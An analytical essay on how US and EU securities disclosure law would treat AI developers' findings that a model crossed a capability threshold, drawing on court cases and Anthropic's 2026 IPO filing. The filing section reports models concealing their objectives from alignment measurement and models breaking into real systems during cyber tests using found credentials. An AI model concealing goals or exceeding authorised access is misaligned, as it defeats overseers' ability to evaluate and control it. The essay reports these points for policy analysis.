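*Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988, reproduced on FindLaw) dealt with facts whose importance depends on uncertain future events. Basic Inc. publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger, then agreed to one. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks are not material until both sides have agreed on a price and structure.

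The Supreme Court rejected this rule and adopted the Second Circuit's balance of probability and magnitude. To judge how likely a merger is, a court can look at whether the board has passed resolutions, hired bankers or opened negotiations. The justices conceded that a clear cut-off would be easier to follow, but they thought any rule based on a single event would cover too much or too little. They also considered a company's wish for secrecy irrelevant to whether a fact is material, although it may affect whether the company has a duty to disclose it.

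A capability threshold is the kind of clear cut-off that *Basic* rejected as a test of materiality. A developer therefore could not safely assume that a finding is immaterial because the model fell just short of the threshold. Crossing it would not automatically make the finding material either, since a company could set its thresholds so low that crossing them had little effect on its business.

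The evidence for a danger does not have to be conclusive either. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned Zicam, a cold remedy that some users blamed for losing their sense of smell. Its nasal products brought in about 70% of Matrixx's product revenue, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Decision in Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano Rejects Bright-Line Rule*. Investors alleged that Matrixx had forecast revenue growth of 50% and then 80%, and had publicly vouched for the product's safety. They also alleged that the company already had evidence of a biological link between the key ingredient and loss of smell, and had done no studies to disprove it, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc., v. Siracusano* (2011).

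Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because there were too few to be statistically significant, so chance might explain them. The justices unanimously disagreed and let the lawsuit continue. Justice Sotomayor wrote that doctors and regulators act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so reasonable investors might too. But according to the New York Times, she added that "the mere existence of reports" was not enough and that courts must consider their source, content and context.

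A finding can be material even if it comes from a small sample. This matters for AI because few threshold findings involve large samples. If Anthropic's survey of 16 staff had suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, the small sample alone would not have made the result immaterial. But a single alarming chatbot answer without context would probably not be material.

Accountants have often treated an error of less than 5% in a figure such as net income as immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), known as SAB 99, the SEC's staff accepted 5% as a first step but said that companies could not rely on it alone. A smaller error may be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, conceals an unlawful transaction, helps managers earn a bonus or affects compliance with regulations. It may also be material if it concerns a small part of the business that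 managers have described as important to future profits. This last factor could apply to an unreleased AI model, which earns nothing but which managers may have described to investors as the company's future.

SAB 99 states the SEC staff's views and is not a binding rule. It covers errors in financial statements, and a footnote leaves open whether an event can be material for non-financial reasons. It also gives managers more freedom to judge what is material, because it rejects a fixed percentage. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied letters between companies and the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin.

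### Drill cores and test results

An early evaluation result resembles the first drill core from Kidd 55. Each is a small sample of something much larger, and experts can disagree about how much it proves. In both cases, only the company has the evidence, and it may have a good reason to stay quiet for a while. A mining company may want to buy land first, and an AI developer may want to fix a weakness before attackers hear of it.

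Managers' response to a result can also show how important they think it is. OpenAI delayed Astra and told the US government about it before the company was sure what the model could do. A listed company that took similar steps in secret would struggle to argue later that the finding was trivial. Employees who traded its shares in the meantime would be in much the same position as the Texas Gulf Sulphur insiders.

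The judges also disagreed about the press release. The majority wanted the company to publish its drilling results and let investors judge them. Judge Moore replied that investors would have had to send the figures to a school of mines to have them interpreted. An AI developer can likewise publish detailed test results, which few investors understand, or only its own conclusion, which they have to take on trust. The majority's approach seems better for AI, because specialists can interpret the results for everyone else. Results detailed enough to help an attacker are an exception.

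The comparison is limited because a model's abilities change with further training, better prompts and new tools, so a finding can soon be out of date, whereas the amount of ore under Kidd 55 was fixed and more drilling would eventually show how much there was. A failed test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a barren core is that the ground lacks ore.

A threshold finding can be both good and bad news for shareholders, unlike the copper discovery, which was only good. A model that can find software flaws by itself is valuable but also dangerous, so investors might expect higher sales but a later release. The share price might then hardly move, even though both facts were important. SAB 99 treats an expected market reaction as useful evidence of materiality, but does not let a company rely on the lack of one to show that information is immaterial.

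The people who lost money from the silence about the Timmins ore discovery had sold shares or land too cheaply. If a developer conceals a dangerous capability, the victims may have no dealings with the company. Their losses count under the materiality test only if they would matter to an investor.

### An invented example

Suppose a listed AI developer worth $1.5 trillion finds that a new model may have crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. The finding has a 30% chance of delaying the model's release, which would cost the company $20 billion. There is also a 1% chance that somebody will use the model to do $1 trillion of harm to other people. The company would bear 5% of that harm through lawsuits, fines and lost business. These numbers are invented.

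| Outcome | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected cost | Expected cost to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | 30% | $20 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Harm to others | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |

The expected cost of the delay is 0.4% of the company's value. The catastrophe's harm to others has a higher expected cost, but shareholders would bear only $0.5 billion of it, about 0.03% of the company's value. The delay is therefore 12 times as important to shareholders as the catastrophe.

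Courts do not decide materiality by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size and comparing the result with a cut-off. Investors may worry more about a 1% chance of losing $50 billion than the expected loss of $500 million suggests. A $20 billion loss would also be large compared with most companies' annual profits, even if it is small compared with this company's total value. A court might well decide that the finding was material, but mainly because of the delay.

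Judging a finding by its expected cost to shareholders can make it seem less important as the danger grows. Suppose the managers decide to release the model on time without better safeguards, so the chance of a delay falls to zero and the chance of a catastrophe doubles to 2%. The expected harm to other people rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, but the expected cost to shareholders falls from $6.5 billion to $1 billion.

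Whether a finding is material also depends on the company's size. An expected loss of $6 billion is 0.4% of this developer's value, but it would be 12% of the value of a developer worth $50 billion. The larger company could more easily argue that the finding was immaterial, even if the two models were equally dangerous.

Even a company that discloses the finding may leave out what the public most needs to know. Investors want to know how long the delay will last and what it will cost. The company could describe the delay to them accurately without saying what the model can do, who can use it or how well the company protects it from theft, all of which a health agency would want to know.

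### Material effects or abstract capabilities

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025) that disclosure rules should focus on how AI affects a company's operations, customers and finances. They see capability thresholds as arbitrary and technical, whereas investors, courts and legislators already understand materiality. They want the SEC to explain which AI risks are material, require each company to report annually on how it manages AI, and add AI incidents to the events that companies report on Form 8-K.

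Their examples of AI incidents include a model that misprices loans, a service outage, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. A change to the technology would require a report only if it had a meaningful effect on the business.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-K filings, which 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025, to find out what companies already disclose. Most concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships and licensing deals, and safety rarely came up. The researchers used a language model to classify the tone of the filings that had enough text, and it labelled 4,952 (about two-thirds) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet together made only 56 of the filings.

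These figures show that companies rarely use current reports to warn investors about AI, but they do not show how much bad news they withheld. Measuring that would require a separate count of the events they could have reported. Most of the reports are positive, which is unsurprising because companies must file a Form 8-K for important agreements, and these are usually good news. The low numbers for the largest companies are perhaps more informative, although a deal or failure has to be very big to be material to a company of that size.

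There is a good case for the proposal. A developer writes its own thresholds and can change them, and two developers may define the same danger differently. A lost customer or a delayed product is easier to verify. Strauss and colleagues would also count important changes to a model's safety guardrails as possible incidents. They suggest that a company look more closely when its models produce harmful answers unusually often, or when users get around the safeguards more easily, and then decide whether to report.

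A threshold finding can be material before it affects the developer's business, so material effects and capabilities should not be contrasted too sharply. The Second Circuit considered the first drill core at Timmins material because of what might follow, even though it had not yet affected Texas Gulf Sulphur's operations, customers or earnings. A rule that required an effect on the business first would be narrower than the test courts already use.

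In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) say the idea of a runaway superintelligence does not belong in corporate filings. They think the risks companies need to disclose come from competition for profits and market share. But competition can also tempt a company to release a dangerous model too soon, and this risk falls partly on people outside the market. In the invented example, outsiders bear $9.5 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm.

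### Does the harm come back to the company?

Supporters of an investor test can reply that a company would eventually pay for much of the harm it causes. Victims may sue, customers may leave, and governments may fine the company or restrict its products. Strauss and colleagues argue that markets also give cheaper capital to companies that manage AI well. They point to the growing number of lawsuits over AI, including one that a court allowed to proceed in May 2025 against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's suicide. They also count 14 class actions in 2024 by investors who said companies had misled them about AI, up from seven in 2023.

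In *Matrixx*, the people who said they had lost their sense of smell were the company's own customers, and they knew which product they had used. If they were right, the company faced lawsuits and falling sales of the products that brought in most of its revenue, so the injury to customers was also important to investors.

A government order can also cost a developer money before a capability has harmed anyone, as the Commerce Department's June order did to Anthropic. A developer whose main product might face a similar order would struggle to argue that a threshold finding is irrelevant to investors. The risk of such an order is probably the best reason to think that many findings about listed developers' most important models are already material.

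But the company may bear only a small share of the harm. In the invented example, it would have to bear 60% before the catastrophe cost its shareholders as much, on average, as the delay. That is unlikely for a biological attack, because the victims might never learn that a model had helped the attacker, and if they did, they would still have to show that the developer was legally responsible. SB 53's penalties would add little to the company's losses.

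Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If the attack did $10 trillion of harm, investors in the $1.5 trillion company could lose at most 15% of that, even if a court held the company responsible for all of it. A pension fund with shares across the economy might lose far more through its other investments, so it would have a financial reason to care. But the cases concern the value of the company's own shares, and do not clearly require managers to consider the rest of an investor's portfolio.

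The reply also assumes that outsiders will learn about the danger. Customers cannot leave over a test result they have never heard of, and a regulator cannot restrict a model without knowing what it can do. If managers expect a finding to stay secret, they may expect it to cost the company less, and so have more reason to call it immaterial.

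## When a company may lawfully stay silent

Under US law, a company may keep a material fact secret unless an SEC rule requires it in a particular filing, or unless something the company has said would mislead investors without it. The company and its insiders also may not trade on the fact while it is secret. If none of these limits applies, a listed developer may stay silent about a model crossing a capability threshold, even if it concludes that investors would want to know.

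In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that a healthcare company could lawfully stay silent about a regulator's demand. The Food and Drug Administration wrote to Abbott in March 1999, days after Abbott filed its annual report, demanding that it fix problems in its diagnostics business. Abbott did not announce the letter. It later paid a $100 million penalty, and investors sued. Judge Easterbrook wrote that US law has no system of "continuous disclosure", so companies may keep quiet about good or bad news until a specific rule requires them to report it. Abbott did not have to correct its annual report either, because the report was accurate when filed.

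### Omissions and half-truths

Rule 10b-5 is the SEC's main antifraud rule. One part of it forbids a company from making an untrue statement of a material fact, or from omitting a material fact needed to keep its statements from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether a company violates this part merely by leaving out something that another rule required it to report.

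Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur, in large terminals. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, relying on Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to describe in their periodic reports any "known trends or uncertainties" reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income.

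The justices unanimously held that investors cannot sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a pure omission, even if Item 303 required the company to speak. Justice Sotomayor relied mainly on the rule's reference to "statements made", which means a court must first identify a statement and then ask whether the omission made it misleading. She compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert.

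Moab and the US government argued that investors know about Item 303, so when a report mentions no threat, they assume there is none. The justices replied that accepting this argument would turn a rule against fraud into a general duty to disclose.

Companies must still comply with Item 303 after *Macquarie*, and the SEC can enforce it. If a threshold finding will probably delay a model that a developer expects to bring in much of next year's revenue, the developer may have to describe this uncertainty in its next quarterly report. If it doesn't, the SEC can act, but investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the silence made another statement misleading. Item 303 probably does not require the developer to report the finding if the danger falls mainly on people outside the company and sales are unlikely to suffer.

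Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter than Rule 10b-5 about registration statements, which companies file before selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue if the statement left out a material fact that SEC rules required, even if the omission made nothing else misleading. They also do not have to prove, as Rule 10b-5 requires, that the company meant to deceive them. The statement must describe known trends and the main factors that make the shares risky, so a finding that threatened an important product would probably have to be disclosed.

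Section 11 applies to the facts as they stood when the registration statement took effect. A developer that made a finding between filing and that date might therefore have to amend the statement. Findings made later fall under the more lenient rules.

### The duty to complete the picture

A company that speaks about a subject needs to disclose only enough to avoid misleading its listeners, not everything it knows. The Supreme Court observed in *Matrixx*, the cold remedy case, that companies can control what they have to disclose by controlling what they say. A developer that publishes detailed safety reports therefore takes more legal risk than one that publishes nothing, a perverse result for anyone who wants openness. Laws such as SB 53 reduce this problem by making some reports compulsory.

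Companies usually present threshold findings as beliefs. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, that a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. But an opinion is not misleading just because someone inside the company disagreed.

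By the same reasoning, a developer that says it believes a model is below a threshold could mislead investors if it has not run the relevant tests, or if the team responsible for them has concluded the opposite. One evaluator's dissent would probably not make the statement misleading.

### Warnings about risks that have already occurred

Listed companies describe the main dangers to their business in the "risk factors" section of their filings, usually as things that "could" or "may" happen. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has twice allowed investors to sue over such wording because the event had allegedly already happened.

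*In re Alphabet* (2021) concerned a software flaw in Google+, Google's former social network. The flaw had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years when Google found it in March 2018. According to the investors, the company's lawyers warned that disclosure would attract regulators to senior managers, who decided to keep the flaw secret. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors included a warning that privacy and security problems could damage the business. The judges thought that a reader would not have guessed from this that such a problem had already occurred. They did not think that fixing the flaw, as Alphabet had done, made it immaterial, because Google's business depends on users' trust.

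*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that improper access to users' data could harm its business and reputation. Investors alleged that Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook replied that its warning was about harm to the business, which had not yet happened. The majority thought that presenting improper access as a mere possibility could still mislead investors if it had already happened. Judge Bumatay dissented on this point because the investors had not shown that the harm had occurred when Facebook filed the report.

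The Supreme Court heard argument in Facebook's appeal on 6 November 2024 but dismissed the case on 22 November without deciding it, saying only that it should not have taken the case. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore stands in the western states, but there is no national rule. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati took a more lenient view in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015), reasoning that risk factors concern the future and give investors little information about the present. Both Ninth Circuit rulings came early in the litigation, when judges assume that the investors' allegations are true.

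### How specific the warnings are

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports that US-listed companies filed for 2020 to 2024. The share that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% to 43% over that period. In the 2024 reports, the risk factors had an average of 2.7 sentences mentioning AI per company.

The researchers then read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology companies. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. The technology companies often attributed societal harm to misuse by others, and usually discussed their own systems in general or hypothetical terms. None of the 50 companies mentioned dangerous capabilities. They included Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds in May 2024, before Alphabet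 filed its report. The sample was small and the keyword search may have missed relevant passages, but the result suggests that annual reports were a poor source of threshold findings.

The law encourages companies to write many warnings. Since 1995 a federal statute has protected listed companies from many lawsuits over failed forecasts if they published the forecasts with meaningful cautionary statements. A long list of possible misfortunes takes little effort to write and, because its terms are general, rarely needs revision. The statute does not protect forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

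### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement for its IPO. The filing's risk factors took up 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

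Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that its models produce a growing share of its code and safety research, and that misaligned behaviour "could undermine that work", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company said its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" because they have become better at concealing their objectives. It wrote that criminals had already used AI in major cyberattacks, and that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm".

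The company also reported that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills writes, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed somebody's personal information. The *Alphabet* and *Facebook* rulings encourage companies to report such past incidents alongside their warnings.

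Mowshowitz (2026) was less impressed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to sound like a normal company. The two reactions are compatible, since a filing can be far more candid than competitors' filings and still leave out much of what its authors believe.

Whether the word "could" misleads depends on exactly what a company says could happen. The examples below are invented and are not allegations. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic was hiding a threshold finding when it filed. The examples assume that the undisclosed fact is material and that Rule 10b-5, as the Ninth Circuit reads it, applies.

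| What the company says | What it has not disclosed | Is the statement misleading? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its models' abilities | A model has crossed its threshold for biological weapons | No, because there is no statement to complete |
| People could misuse its models to do great harm | A model has crossed its threshold for biological weapons | Uncertain, because the harm has not happened |
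| A future model could cross its threshold for biological weapons | A model has crossed its threshold for biological weapons | Probably, because the event has already happened |
| Its ability to test for dangerous capabilities may decline | Its staff have concluded that the main tests no longer work | Probably, because the decline has already happened |

The second row is the hardest case and the most realistic, because companies usually warn about harm rather than test results. Investors would argue that a step towards the harm had already occurred, as it had when Facebook's data was improperly accessed. The company could reply that its warning already implied that the models were dangerous. That reply seems stronger for a developer than it was for Facebook, because Facebook's warning gave readers no reason to infer that anyone had taken the data.

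How important a finding is to investors also depends on what they already know. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Investors would therefore learn less from a similar finding about a later model, but a finding of a much more serious level of ability could still be important.

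Investors could also sue under Section 11 if a registration statement contained one of these gaps. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that they must show their own shares came from the registered offering. This could be difficult for people who bought Anthropic shares on the open market, because insiders could sell shares from outside that offering there from the first day of trading.

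Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also explains that the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. They therefore have more legal freedom to publish a finding that would hurt the share price. But members of the public cannot sue them for keeping it secret.

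### Disclose or abstain

Lawyers call the rule that the insiders at Texas Gulf Sulphur broke "disclose or abstain", because insiders must either make a material secret public or not trade. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court explained that a trader's silence is fraud only if the trader owes the other side a duty to speak. Managers and employees owe that duty to their company's shareholders. In practice they can only abstain, since an engineer has no authority to publish the company's test results.

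The rule also bars the company itself from selling new shares or buying back existing ones while it withholds a material finding. Anthropic raised about $79.4 billion by selling new shares in its IPO, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). A company that repeatedly needs to raise such sums cannot keep a material finding secret for long without giving up a chance to sell shares.

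Staff sales are harder to police, because many employees may hear about a test result. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders other than the founders, including directors and former staff, could sell up to 315 million Anthropic shares from the first trading day. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offering price of $83. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the group could sell at most 10% of its restricted shares at that stage. Novaknown notes that directors and senior officers must report their trades to the SEC but ordinary employees need not, so the public could not easily tell whether people who had seen a worrying result were selling.

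One solution is a preset trading plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the SEC rule that allows it. An employee who knows no material secrets sets the dates, amounts and prices of future sales, or a formula for them. Sales can begin after a waiting period of 30 days for ordinary staff and at least 90 for directors and senior officers. They go ahead even if the employee has since learned something important.

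Reuters reported on 23 July 2026, citing The Information, that Anthropic was considering such plans for all its employees. Companies normally use them only for top executives and some finance and legal staff. *Anthropic considers requiring all employees to sell shares on fixed plans after its IPO* (Dong, 2026, in Chinese) says part of the aim was to let information keep flowing freely inside the company after it went public. In late August, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* still described the idea as something the company had considered. Anthropic does not appear to have announced whether it adopted the requirement.

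Preset trading plans would let safety staff at an AI developer discuss test results widely without stopping their colleagues from selling shares. They would not help an evaluator who already knows about an undisclosed finding and wants to start a plan. They would also remove a reason to disclose, because employees who can sell on schedule whatever the tests show are less likely to press managers to publish a finding so that they can trade.

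### The European rule

In the EU, by contrast, the Market Abuse Regulation requires a company to publish inside information that directly concerns it, meaning precise, non-public information likely to move the price of its securities significantly. This duty applies even if the company has no earlier statement to complete and no periodic report due. The company may delay publication only if it meets certain conditions, so it has to justify its silence, whereas in the US investors or the SEC have to identify a duty to speak.

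A threshold finding can be inside information under EU law even if nobody knows whether it will raise or lower the share price. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Lafonta* (2015), a case about a French investment company that had secretly built up a stake in another firm, that information can be precise without indicating the direction of the price change. A developer therefore can't justify silence about a model that is both more valuable and more dangerous than expected by saying that the price could move either way. But the finding must still be likely to affect the price significantly, so the EU rule, like the American test of materiality, may not require disclosure of dangers that fall mainly on outsiders.

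The duty applies to companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities on an EU market. A developer listed only on Nasdaq is not covered merely because Europeans buy its shares.

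## When the deadline starts to run

A report due within four days can still arrive months late if the company decides when the four days begin. The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, the closest American precedent for prompt reports about a technical danger, gives companies much of the control over when the deadline starts to run. EU law requires companies to publish inside information "as soon as possible", but since June 2026 it has let them withhold the intermediate steps of a long process. Both approaches are hard to apply to AI evaluations, because a model rarely crosses a capability threshold at one clear moment.

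### The SEC's two-step clock

Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K (SEC, 2023), a listed company that discovers a cybersecurity incident must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material. If it is, the company has four business days to file a current report describing the incident and its likely effects on the business. The four days run from the decision, so a company that discovers an incident on 2 March 2026 and decides on 20 March that it is material has until 26 March to report it.

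The rule has two steps because companies usually know little in the first hours after an attack. The SEC accepted that most of them could not judge materiality on the day of discovery, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year. Companies may investigate first, but they may not wait until they know everything. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include a board committee putting off its meeting beyond the time it normally needs to convene and a company rewriting its procedures to give itself more time.

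Outside such obvious cases, the company controls the first step. The rule sets no number of days for it, and outsiders cannot see when managers knew enough to decide. The four days do not start until managers decide. Managers who delay may have broken the rule, but to show this, the SEC would have to learn of the attack and then work out who knew what and when.

Most companies that have filed under Item 1.05 have done so quickly. Debevoise counted 26 of them by February 2025. The median time from detecting an incident to reporting it was 4.5 business days, and the average was 7.88. Nearly half filed within four business days of detection, so they would have met the deadline even if it had started to run at detection. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025), which proposes a similar item for AI, concludes that the cyber rule seems to have worked. But the figures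 cover only companies that filed, so they leave out attacks that managers judged immaterial or never assessed.

Many companies have also reported attacks without first deciding whether they were material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material and to announce others under Item 8.01, a voluntary category with no deadline. Before that statement, 17 companies had used Item 1.05. Nine did so in the rest of 2024, while the number using Item 8.01 rose from six to 28.

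By May 2026, Debevoise's tracker listed 29 companies that had reported under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, including five under both, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). That would be only three more companies under Item 1.05 in 15 months, so the two counts may not be strictly comparable. Few of the companies that reported voluntarily later decided that the incident was material. Perhaps most of the attacks were minor, or some companies preferred not to decide.

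AT&T's experience is relevant to a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous capability. In July 2024 the company reported under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen phone and text-message records for nearly all its customers, but said it had not determined whether the theft was likely to materially affect its finances. The SEC's staff questioned its use of the mandatory item and disagreed with its view that an incident could be material without material effects to describe.

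A developer that knew what a model might do, but not how this would affect its business, could be in the same position. If it had not yet judged the finding material, the staff's approach suggests disclosing it under the voluntary item. The developer could also report early under the mandatory item, because the staff accept that an incident can be plainly material before its full scope is known. The company then reports what it knows and amends the filing later, as 13 of the first 26 companies did.

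Item 1.05 does not cover threshold findings, because a test result is not a breach of the company's systems. *Quality over Quantity* proposes an AI item that, like the one Strauss and colleagues suggest, depends on effects on the business, so a test result would not start the four-day deadline there either. A developer would first have to experience the consequences of a finding and then judge them material, so the deadline could start to run even later than under the cyber rule.

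Item 1.05 was apparently still unchanged in early December 2026, but its future is uncertain. SEC chair Paul Atkins (2026) invited comments, in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, on how to limit the agency's general disclosure rules to material information. Five financial trade associations replied in April that the SEC should rescind or greatly narrow Item 1.05, according to Free Writings & Perspectives. They had already asked for its repeal in a *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. According to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, they argue that confidential reports to bank regulators already give the government what it needs, without alerting attackers.

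In *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, Hunton expected an autumn proposal that might cover cybersecurity. The changes the SEC proposed on 13 November concern executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Companies were still using Item 1.05 in the summer. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, an explanatory guide, cites a report that River Financial Corp filed on 25 June and amended three times.

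### Intermediate steps and final events in the EU

Under Article 17 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, the duty to publish begins, in principle, when information becomes precise and price-sensitive, whether or not anyone at the company has formally decided that it is. That moment is hard to identify when the process takes weeks or months.

In the leading case, an investor named Markus Geltl sued the carmaker Daimler, claiming it had taken too long to disclose that its head, Jürgen Schrempp, planned to leave. Schrempp told the chairman of the supervisory board on 17 May 2005 that he was thinking of leaving early. More directors and managers heard about the plan over the next two months. The supervisory board approved it on 28 July, Daimler announced it within minutes, and the shares rose sharply. Geltl had sold his shares before the announcement and sought damages.

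In *Geltl v. Daimler* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an intermediate step can be inside information in its own right. Schrempp's conversation in May could therefore qualify because it had already taken place, whatever the board decided later. For a future event, the court required a realistic prospect that it would occur, and held that a large possible effect on the share price does not lower the probability required.

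American courts weigh an event's probability against its magnitude, so a remote catastrophe could be material in the US and still be too unlikely to count as a future event under *Geltl*. But a developer could not dismiss a test result as too unlikely, because the result, like Schrempp's conversation, has already happened. The question is whether it would move the share price.

EU legislators wrote the ruling on intermediate steps into the Market Abuse Regulation, but since 5 June 2026 companies have had to publish only the final event in a "protracted process", as Arthur Cox's *EU MAR Reforms* (2026) explains. If a company can no longer keep an earlier step confidential, it must publish that step as soon as possible. People who know about a step that qualifies as inside information are still barred from trading on it.

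The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2026) describes a protracted process as a series of actions, steps or decisions, at least some of them the company's own, aimed at an intended result. The regulation took effect on 19 July, according to Ganado Advocates' *Publication of EU delegated regulations supplementing the Market Abuse Regulation* (2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) list 35 final events. For 16 of them, the moment of disclosure depends at least partly on the company's governing body, such as when it approves the terms of a merger. If the board has delegated such a decision to a committee or the chief executive, the duty begins when the delegate decides, even if the company waits for the full board.

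AI evaluations are not on the list. The closest entry is the clinical trial of a drug, which a company must announce as soon as possible after concluding it, not when the first patients respond. By analogy, a developer could wait until it had finished testing. But a trial's protocol normally sets how many patients will take part and when the trial will end, whereas a developer can add another round of tests. Staff may also be using the model while testing continues.

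For processes that are not on the list, the company chooses the final event itself and must be able to justify that choice if the regulator asks. Jones Day's *Inside Information in Protracted Processes* (2026) therefore predicts that the list will provide only some legal clarity. A developer could choose its safety committee's conclusion that a model has crossed a threshold, or it could argue that testing is a step towards release and that the final event is the decision to release. The second choice could delay disclosure by weeks, and the regulator might not know to ask about it. If the finding is an event in its own right rather than a step in a longer process, the rule is stricter and the developer would have to publish it as soon as possible.

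### Why a crossing has no clear date

A model's test score depends on the test conditions. Better instructions can bring out an ability that a plain question does not. A model that can run code and read the error messages can correct an attack that would otherwise have failed. More computing power lets a model reason for longer or make more attempts.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task each time it tries, and that the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 87% for a hundred. The same model may therefore fall below a threshold if the tester allows ten attempts and above it if the tester allows a hundred. One could date the crossing to the end of training, to the day somebody found the right method, or to the day somebody ran the longer test.

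A model that is below the threshold can also reach the required score by luck. If a test has 40 tasks and a score of 20 counts as crossing the threshold, a model with a true success rate of 45%, just below the required 50%, would still score 20 or more about 32% of the time. Over three independent rounds of testing, it would do so at least once 68% of the time. If every high score started a deadline, developers would report many models that had not crossed the threshold.

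Requiring two high scores in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm from 32% to 10%, but it also misses dangerous models more often. A model with a true success rate of 55% would score high in one round 79% of the time and in two consecutive rounds 62% of the time. Real evaluations are messier because, between rounds, testers change the tasks and methods and developers often train the model further.

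Developers also act before they have settled whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI reached a tentative conclusion about Astra before it reached a firm one. Both are threshold findings, but a rule that covered only the firm one would have started the deadline almost four weeks later.

### Claude Opus 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, these protections were meant to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to stop sophisticated criminals or other non-state attackers from stealing its weights. They included separate AI systems that monitored conversations and blocked dangerous material, and more than 100 security controls.

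Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed these protections. It said it would continue testing and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. But it had ruled out the need for the next higher level of protection.

Anthropic began preparing its AI Safety Level 3 protections before it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company did so because it expected that models released soon might cross the threshold. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required the protections. The start of this work would therefore be a poor trigger for a duty to report on Opus 4, since it reflected a forecast about future models.

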